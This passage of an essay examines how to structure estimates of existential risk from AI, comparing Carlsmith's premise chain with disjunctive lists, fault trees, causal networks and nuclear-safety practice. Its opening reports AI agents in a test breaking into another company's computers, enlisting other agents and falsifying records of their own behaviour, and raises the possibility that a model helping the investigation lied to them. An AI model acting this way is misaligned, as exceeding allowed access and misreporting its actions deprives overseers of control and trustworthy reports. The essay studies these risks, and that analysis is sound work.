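Carlsmith defines power as something that helps with many different objectives, so his argument does not require AI systems to want it for its own sake. Access to another company's computers and the help of hundreds of other agents both fit that definition. So does the ability to hide what one has done, which is useful for many purposes. The agents also tried to falsify records of their own behaviour, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

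It seems fairest to count the attack as small-scale misaligned power-seeking, and as a step towards premise 4 rather than an instance of it, because the agents were taking an internal test and premise 4 concerns deployed systems and more than a trillion dollars of damage. If the attack does count as power-seeking, Hadshar's finding that there were no public examples is out of date, and the prediction that followed from her explanation has started to come true. On the stricter reading, the attack adds to the evidence about badly specified goals, and her finding about power-seeking still stands.

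The motive is also uncertain. METR's investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and their data didn't include all the relevant messages. The technology newsletter Platformer quotes their warning that they couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that helped with the analysis, had lied to them. Agents running the same model had taken part in the test.

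People can also agree about the motive and draw different conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as Platformer reports. Someone else might accept all of METR's findings and see mainly a badly designed test and poor security.

If people decide whether an incident fits the premises only after seeing whether it helps their case, fixing the premises in advance loses its advantage. It would be fairer to write down in 2026 what will count as power-seeking, then have several people classify each new incident without seeing one another's answers. If most serious incidents involved AI systems pursuing power against their designers' intentions, that would support Carlsmith's choice of premises. If most involved ruthless people using obedient systems, that would count against treating his figure as most of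 the risk.

Such a tally would still be biased toward catastrophes that produce visible incidents. METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face because it happened over a few days and left records. When a town gradually stops making its own decisions because its AI systems make better ones, there is no attack to report and nobody to invite investigators in.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

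A list of incidents can show that a known scenario deserves more weight, but it is less useful for scenarios that nobody has imagined. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford calls a similar difficulty in science the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. This method is good only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of later theories that would have fitted the evidence they had.

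One of Stanford's cases is Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the next generation. Stanford argues that he didn't consider a different kind of explanation, in which parents and children resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Darwin could have tested his theory more carefully without coming across that alternative.

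Carlsmith's examples of catastrophes outside his premises, such as accidental deployment, resemble the ones his premises cover. When he asked Soares what else might fall outside, Soares mentioned accidental deployment and a general category of "weird and surprising violations" of the conditions. Carlsmith also suggested that the ways an AI could overpower humanity that nobody can think of yet might be the largest group "by far". Those would still fit his premises, which don't specify how AI systems gain power, but an unimagined catastrophe in which no AI system seeks power would fall outside them.

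Surprises could also be good. Soares said most of his hope lay in something he hadn't thought of. A forecaster can account for good surprises by lowering the credences of premises 3 to 5, but needs to account for unimagined catastrophes outside the premises separately, in the residual.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), study how people should reason when they may later become aware of new possibilities, a change they call awareness growth. The usual rule for learning from evidence covers only cases where people discover that something they had already considered is true, so it doesn't tell them how to change their credences when they first think of a possibility. One proposed rule is to give the new possibility some credence while keeping the ratios between credences in the old ones the same. Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality doesn't always require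 this.

Suppose someone gives an AI takeover a probability of 6% and an AI-assisted coup 3%. They then hear about gradual disempowerment for the first time and give it 2%. Under the proposed rule, they should still consider a takeover twice as likely as a coup. But the new idea might convince them that AI systems will rarely need to seize power, because people will hand it over. They could then reasonably lower their estimate for a takeover to 4% and leave the coup at 3%. Hearing about the new possibility has changed their view of an old one, although they have learned nothing new about how AI systems behave.

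This limits the use of a residual, which is probability reserved for catastrophes that nobody has described. Someone could set it at 3% and raise it if researchers kept discovering plausible catastrophes. But they couldn't predict which of their other credences the next discovery would change, because that depends on what the discovery is.

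## Other ways to structure the estimate

A residual leaves room for catastrophes outside the premises, but it doesn't help anyone think of them. Other structures might do better because they fix different things before anyone estimates any probabilities. Carlsmith fixed one route to catastrophe and asked how likely each step was. An author could instead fix the catastrophe and look for every route to it, or list what humanity needs to survive and ask how likely we are to get everything on the list.

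### Conditions for survival

In a conjunctive model, such as a premise chain, all the conditions must hold for the catastrophe to occur, while in a disjunctive model any one of them is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Carlsmith's report as an example of a conjunctive model and a post by Soares as an example of a disjunctive one.

The structure of an estimate limits its result. Carlsmith's scenario requires every premise to be true, so someone who gives premise 1 a 65% chance can't give the scenario more than 65%, however likely they think the other premises are. If the estimate instead assumes that any one of several failures would be fatal, someone who gives one of them a 65% chance can't put the overall risk below 65%.

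In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares explains that he thinks survival is a narrow target, in response to people who thought he saw catastrophe that way. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AGI within our lifetimes at over 90%.

His conditions for survival fall into three groups. The first concerns the state of the world, where a leading organisation needs a workable plan for using AGI to prevent disaster, enough time to carry it out, and governments that don't interfere. The second is that researchers solve the technical problem, noticing every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it and doing much of the work without an AGI to study. The third is that the organisation that builds the first AGI can tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and keep its technology from leaking.

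Soares calls this a toy model and concedes that a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination, so failing one condition wouldn't always be fatal. He also concedes that the conditions are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one of them is more likely to meet the others. Multiplying their separate probabilities therefore makes survival look less likely than it is.

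Suppose survival requires ten conditions, and there is a 15% chance that humanity is competent. A competent humanity has a 95% chance of meeting each condition, and otherwise the chance is 30%. Each condition then has about a 40% chance of being met overall, and multiplying across all ten as if the conditions were independent gives a survival chance of about 0.01%. The correct figure is 9%. Soares says that however many problems he lists, his probability of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. In this example, the survival chance does fall below 15%, because even a competent humanity can fail, but it stays far above 0.01%.

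The commenter titotal pointed out that the list skips a step. Failing to align an early AGI leads to ruin only if that AGI can defeat humanity, and Soares neither stated this as a premise nor gave it a probability. Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied with reasons to expect the AGI to win. One was that AlphaGo Zero had surpassed centuries of human thinking about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. His reasons support giving the missing step a high probability. Carlsmith's structure includes this step as premise 5, so anyone using it has to estimate that probability.

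Soares's list also omits some scenarios. It leaves out misuse, which could cause a catastrophe even if every condition on the list holds, though Soares expects misuse to be more manageable in that case. He also allows that people might avoid the alignment problem altogether, for instance by learning to copy human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI, so humanity could survive even if some of the conditions fail.

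A list of alternatives can also support a single premise in a chain. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published, argues that an AGI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform people. It would have many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, and the paper argues that any one of them would be enough. Someone who accepts this argument would keep all six premises but give premise 5 a higher probability.

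### One set of credences in different structures

Suppose that developers could fail to align advanced AI and that governments could fail to stop a small group from seizing power with it. Out of 100 equally likely futures, neither fails in 60, only the developers fail in 15, only the governments fail in 10, and both fail in 15.

If either failure is always catastrophic, the risk is 40%. Someone can reach that figure by listing what has to go right. Alignment succeeds in 70 of 100 futures, and the governments also succeed in 60 of those 70 (86%), so the chance that both succeed is 70% × 86%, or 60%, which leaves a 40% risk.

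Listing what could go wrong should give the same answer, but it is easy to get wrong. Suppose alignment fails in 30 of 100 futures and the governments fail in 25. Adding the two gives 55%, which is too high because it counts twice the 15 futures in which both fail. Treating the failures as independent gives 47.5%, which is still too high because in this example they tend to happen together. Counting each future only under the first failure on the list that occurs in it gives the correct total of 40%, which is 30% for alignment plus 10% for the futures in which alignment succeeds and the governments fail.

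A longer list of routes to catastrophe gives an author more chances to count the same future twice. The author might list misuse, an arms race and weak regulation separately, although a single disaster could involve all three.

In the example so far, either failure is certain to cause a catastrophe and nothing else can cause one. Neither assumption applies in the table.

| What happens | Chance | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Percentage points of risk |
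|---|---|---|---|
| Both efforts succeed | 60% | 2% | 1.2 |
| Only alignment fails | 15% | 70% | 10.5 |
| Only the governments fail | 10% | 50% | 5.0 |
| Both fail | 15% | 90% | 13.5 |
| Total | 100% | | 30.2 |

A premise chain that required both failures and then a catastrophe would include only the fourth row and give 13.5%. A disjunctive list in which either failure is fatal would give 40%. The same person, whose actual probability of catastrophe is 30.2%, could publish either figure without changing their beliefs about how often the two efforts fail.

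The AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen favours something close to this table, a tree with conditions for success as well as for failure. He objects that a good outcome also needs many things to go right, so it doesn't follow just because one of Carlsmith's premises is false. Even if alignment turns out to be easy, people might align AI systems to today's values and make those values impossible to change. Larsen also wants the tree to show what could avert disaster. For example, laboratories and countries might agree to wait until researchers have solved alignment, or governments might improve computer security and shut down dangerous training runs.

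Such a tree gets large quickly. Six yes-or-no questions have 64 possible combinations of answers, and few people could give a considered probability of catastrophe for each. A simpler version would keep Carlsmith's premises in order and ask, for each one, how likely a catastrophe would be if that premise were the first to fail. This would take twelve numbers instead of six and give a total probability that includes catastrophes in which a premise fails, although people might still overlook dangers on a branch that looks safe.

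Including success also means deciding what counts as success, and Carlsmith thought Lifland's version of that question was too broad. A tree could avoid this problem if the end of each branch recorded only whether a particular catastrophe had happened.

### Fault trees, event trees and causal networks

Engineers have long used diagrams that combine alternatives with joint requirements. A fault tree, like the one in the experiment with car mechanics, starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate marks causes that must occur together, and an OR gate marks causes that are each sufficient. An event tree starts from an event such as a burst pipe and works forwards to the different outcomes that could follow, depending on which safety systems respond. A fault tree can miss causes of the chosen failure, and an event tree can miss accidents that begin with some other event.

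Murray, Barrett and colleagues combine parts of both in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), and have tested their method mainly on cyberattacks. As a simplified example, suppose an attacker has to get into a company's network and then run malicious software that works. The attacker can try two ways in: tricking an employee, which has a 30% chance of success, and exploiting a software flaw, which has a 20% chance. The malicious software works half the time.

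If the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. The whole attack then has a 22% chance of success. Calculating each complete route first gives 15% and 10%. Combining those in the same way gives 23.5%, which is too high because it treats the malicious software as having two separate chances to work. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by calculating a shared step only once.

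The attacker might also get in by a method nobody listed. Modellers can allow for this with a leak term, the probability that an event happens through a cause outside the diagram. With a 5% leak, the attacker's chance of getting in rises from 44% to 46.8%. A leak term works like the residual in a premise chain, but for a single step. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the leak term's importance and don't claim to have included every path, but they set it to zero to keep their first version simple.

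Even a well-judged leak term covers only the gaps within a scenario. Murray and colleagues' example types of attacker, target and method combine into 560 possible scenarios, from which they select a much smaller number to model. They say their selection favours scenarios that have been common in the past, but they expect entirely new combinations to be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That assumption is reasonable for one year but not for a forecast that runs to 2070.

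To build a causal network, an analyst chooses a set of variables and draws an arrow from each one to the variables it directly affects. The network doesn't need to branch like a tree. In a Bayesian network, the common version, each variable needs a probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In the survival example, humanity's competence could be one variable with arrows to all ten conditions, which would prevent anyone from mistakenly multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities.

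A network can also show one policy affecting two routes in opposite directions. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post about ways AI could go wrong, notes that restricting powerful models to governments and trusted organisations could reduce some risks, but that worries about concentrated power are a reason to distribute AI more widely. Suppose a restriction lowered the risk of catastrophic misuse by criminals from 3% to 1% but raised the risk of a coup from 2% to 4.5%. If the two risks don't overlap, the total would rise from 5% to 5.5%, but someone who modelled only criminal misuse would conclude that the restriction had reduced the risk.

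*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map the whole debate about AI catastrophes. The team extended Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements, reviewed the literature and consulted experts. They then built a software version that can take probability estimates. The map shows how the disputed hypotheses relate to each other, so it can include disagreements that don't fit in a list of six premises. The team called the model preliminary in a series of posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*.

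Large networks need many probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with three others pointing to it needs eight, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard Bayesian networks also can't directly represent feedback loops, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Gradual disempowerment depends on such loops, since each loss of influence makes the others harder to reverse. A modeller could represent the loops by repeating every variable for each year, but that would require even more probabilities.

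Murray and colleagues also don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption. These tools are therefore weakest for some of the scenarios that Carlsmith's premises leave out.

### What risk modellers dispute and can't test

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They focused on AI misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with some loss-of-control risks. Their question differed from Carlsmith's, but they had to make many of the same structural choices.

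The field has no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. If two groups model the same scenario with different structures, their results are hard to compare.

Experts also disagree about how finely to divide a scenario. Smaller steps can be easier to judge, but every extra quantity could be correlated with all the others. Five quantities give 10 pairs to consider, and ten give 45. Most current models assume the quantities are independent. Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

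Murray and colleagues give another reason to stop dividing the estimate. An expert who estimates whether a government's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything they know about such attacks, including methods they couldn't name. If the expert has to estimate each method on a list, the result omits any method missing from the list. The same could be true of AI catastrophes, although experts have far less experience to draw on.

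Workshop participants suggested that many current methods produce lower bounds on the risk, because every model covers only some scenarios. Carlsmith also describes estimates based on his premises as lower bounds. A lower bound can help compare two safeguards, but it can't show that an AI system is safe enough to release. There is no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is large enough.

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods, but there are no such records for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Workshop participants proposed partial checks. Researchers could measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers in a controlled trial, then compare the result with the figure used in the model. They could also change the model's inputs and measure how much the estimate changes. Even a model that passed both checks could leave out the most important route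 to catastrophe.

Murray and colleagues also tested a cybersecurity expert who was reviewing twelve of their probabilities. They had falsified three, along with the reasons given for them, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one person and tested the numbers rather than the structure. A similar test of structure would be to remove a step or a whole route and see whether the expert notices. The fault-tree experiment suggests that many experts would not notice the omission.

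### Whether a catastrophe comes first

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, fix three outcomes and one event that may come before them. The outcomes are human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over its future. The event is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, which anyone using the method has to define. If E means that at least one of the outcomes happens and C means that the catastrophe happens, then:

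P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E and not C)

The first term covers existential outcomes in futures where the specified catastrophe happens. The second covers existential outcomes in futures where it doesn't. Sienicki and Sienicki give gradual disempowerment as an example of the second. They say that leaving out the second term requires explicitly assuming that its probability is zero. They don't estimate either term.

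Their equation has the same form as the one for the residual, but it divides the possibilities differently. The table shows where four scenarios fall under each division.

| | Civilisation-scale catastrophe | No such catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All six premises true | AI systems seize control in a war that kills billions | AI systems quietly steal trillions of dollars to keep themselves running, and end up in control |
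| At least one premise false | AI makes a nuclear war more likely, and the survivors never recover | Gradual disempowerment |

With this structure, anyone estimating the total has to consider gradual disempowerment or something like it, whereas readers of Carlsmith's premises can overlook it. It also separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that humanity avoids an existential outcome afterwards.

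Sienicki and Sienicki warn against judging safeguards only by the chance that a catastrophe becomes existential. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and 20% of catastrophes are existential, so the existential risk is 2%. A safeguard then halves the chance of a catastrophe to 5%, mostly by preventing milder ones, so 30% of the remaining ones are existential. A catastrophe is now more likely to be existential if it happens, but the overall existential risk has fallen to 1.5%.

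The two terms cover every route to the three outcomes, but an author still has to think of those routes in order to estimate the terms. "No catastrophe" is a very broad category, and someone who thinks only of gradual disempowerment could easily set its probability too low. Sienicki and Sienicki's wording of the outcomes also doesn't specify how influence has to be distributed among people. If a dozen people used obedient AI systems to rule everyone else forever, it is unclear whether humanity would have lost its influence.

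### The nuclear precedent

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. Jackson and colleagues cite it as an inspiration for their work on AI. The study's team, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, put the chance of a reactor core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They had very few serious accidents to count, so they built the estimate from the chances of smaller failures. Unlike Carlsmith, they could use records of how often many of the components involved, such as pumps and valves, had failed.

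In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis told the Commission that the general method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group also said that nobody could prove such trees complete, and that analysts could only try to give reasonable assurance that what they left out contributed little to the risk. It was not convinced that the study had given this assurance for fires and earthquakes, which the study had treated as minor. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

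By that standard, someone who presents the product of Carlsmith's credences as the total risk would need to show that the risk that the premises leave out is small compared with 5%. They wouldn't need to list every possible catastrophe to do this.

The Commission's later guidance, first issued in 2009, treats completeness as a separate source of uncertainty from the numbers and the model. It distinguishes omissions that analysts know about from those they don't. For a known omission, such as fires in one part of a plant, analysts can extend the model, or calculate an upper limit on the risk and show that it is too small to affect the decision. For unknown omissions, regulators rely on safety margins and several layers of protection, which should help even if an accident starts in a way nobody expected.

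People estimating AI risk could handle known omissions in the same way. If they could defend an upper limit of 0.1% for some route, they could reasonably leave that route out of a 5% estimate. Such a low limit would be hard to defend for coups or gradual disempowerment, so those need their own estimates. Carlsmith suggested a limit for power-seeking scenarios outside his premises, but it was about half of the risk, far too high to justify leaving them out.

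Unknown omissions are harder to handle in AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine industries all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. An engineer can show that a containment building will withstand a certain pressure, whatever causes it. AI developers can't yet offer comparable guarantees because they don't understand well enough how their systems work internally. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify.

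Nuclear regulators can also approve a plant without estimating the probability of accidents nobody has imagined, provided that its protections are good enough. But an estimate of the total existential risk from AI has to include the residual risk from scenarios nobody has imagined.

### One event, two structures

Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different structures and comparing the results. In their view, agreement should increase confidence, and disagreement can show which assumptions matter most. Two models might agree about which safeguard would help most even if their total risk estimates differ widely. But agreement is much weaker evidence if both models leave out the same route to harm. If different groups build the models, disagreement could come from differences between the groups rather than between the structures.

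Researchers could avoid that last problem by asking the same forecasters to estimate the same event twice. The event might be that, by 2070, nearly everyone has permanently lost power, either to AI systems or to the few people who control them. In one version, forecasters would judge Carlsmith's first five premises and then the residual. (Premise 6 isn't needed, because the event doesn't have to be an existential catastrophe.) In the other version, they would divide the event among several routes that don't overlap, plus a line for anything else. An imaginary forecaster might answer like this:

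| Premises | Answer | Routes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens with all five premises true | 4% | AI systems take power | 5% |
| The event happens with a premise false | 2% | People take power using AI | 3% |
| | | People lose power gradually | 2% |
| | | Any other way | 1% |
| Total | 6% | Total | 11% |

Both totals estimate the probability of the same event, so a consistent forecaster would make them equal. Without the residuals, the totals would be 4% and 10%, and nobody could tell whether the forecaster had been inconsistent or had left different things out of each.

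Half the forecasters should start with the premises and half with the routes, and each should wait a few weeks before making the second estimate. Otherwise they might remember their first total and try to match it, as Carlsmith did. The researchers should compare each person's two totals before taking any medians, to avoid the ambiguity in the superforecasters' results.

Afterwards, forecasters could see both totals, choose a final figure and explain the choice. If many raised their lower total because working from the premises had led them to overlook coups, that would be evidence against relying on the premises alone. If many lowered their higher total because they had counted the same takeover under two routes, the problem would be the list of routes.

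Forty forecasters spending two hours on each version would need 160 hours, about as many as two typical sceptics spent on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study. The comparison couldn't show which total was closer to the truth. To learn something about accuracy, the researchers could add questions with answers due within a year, such as whether AI agents will break into another company's systems during a test. The results would be only weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2070, but they would show whether one structure regularly produced worse forecasts.

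No published study appears to have made this comparison for AI. Soares came close by trying both the three-premise and six-premise versions of Carlsmith's argument, but he was only one person, and he gave no residual for either. The superforecasters' two sets of questions covered different events. Jackson and colleagues compare the assumptions and strengths of two proposed methods, one that uses scenarios and one that uses Bayesian networks, but they don't report what happens when the same people estimate the same risk with both.
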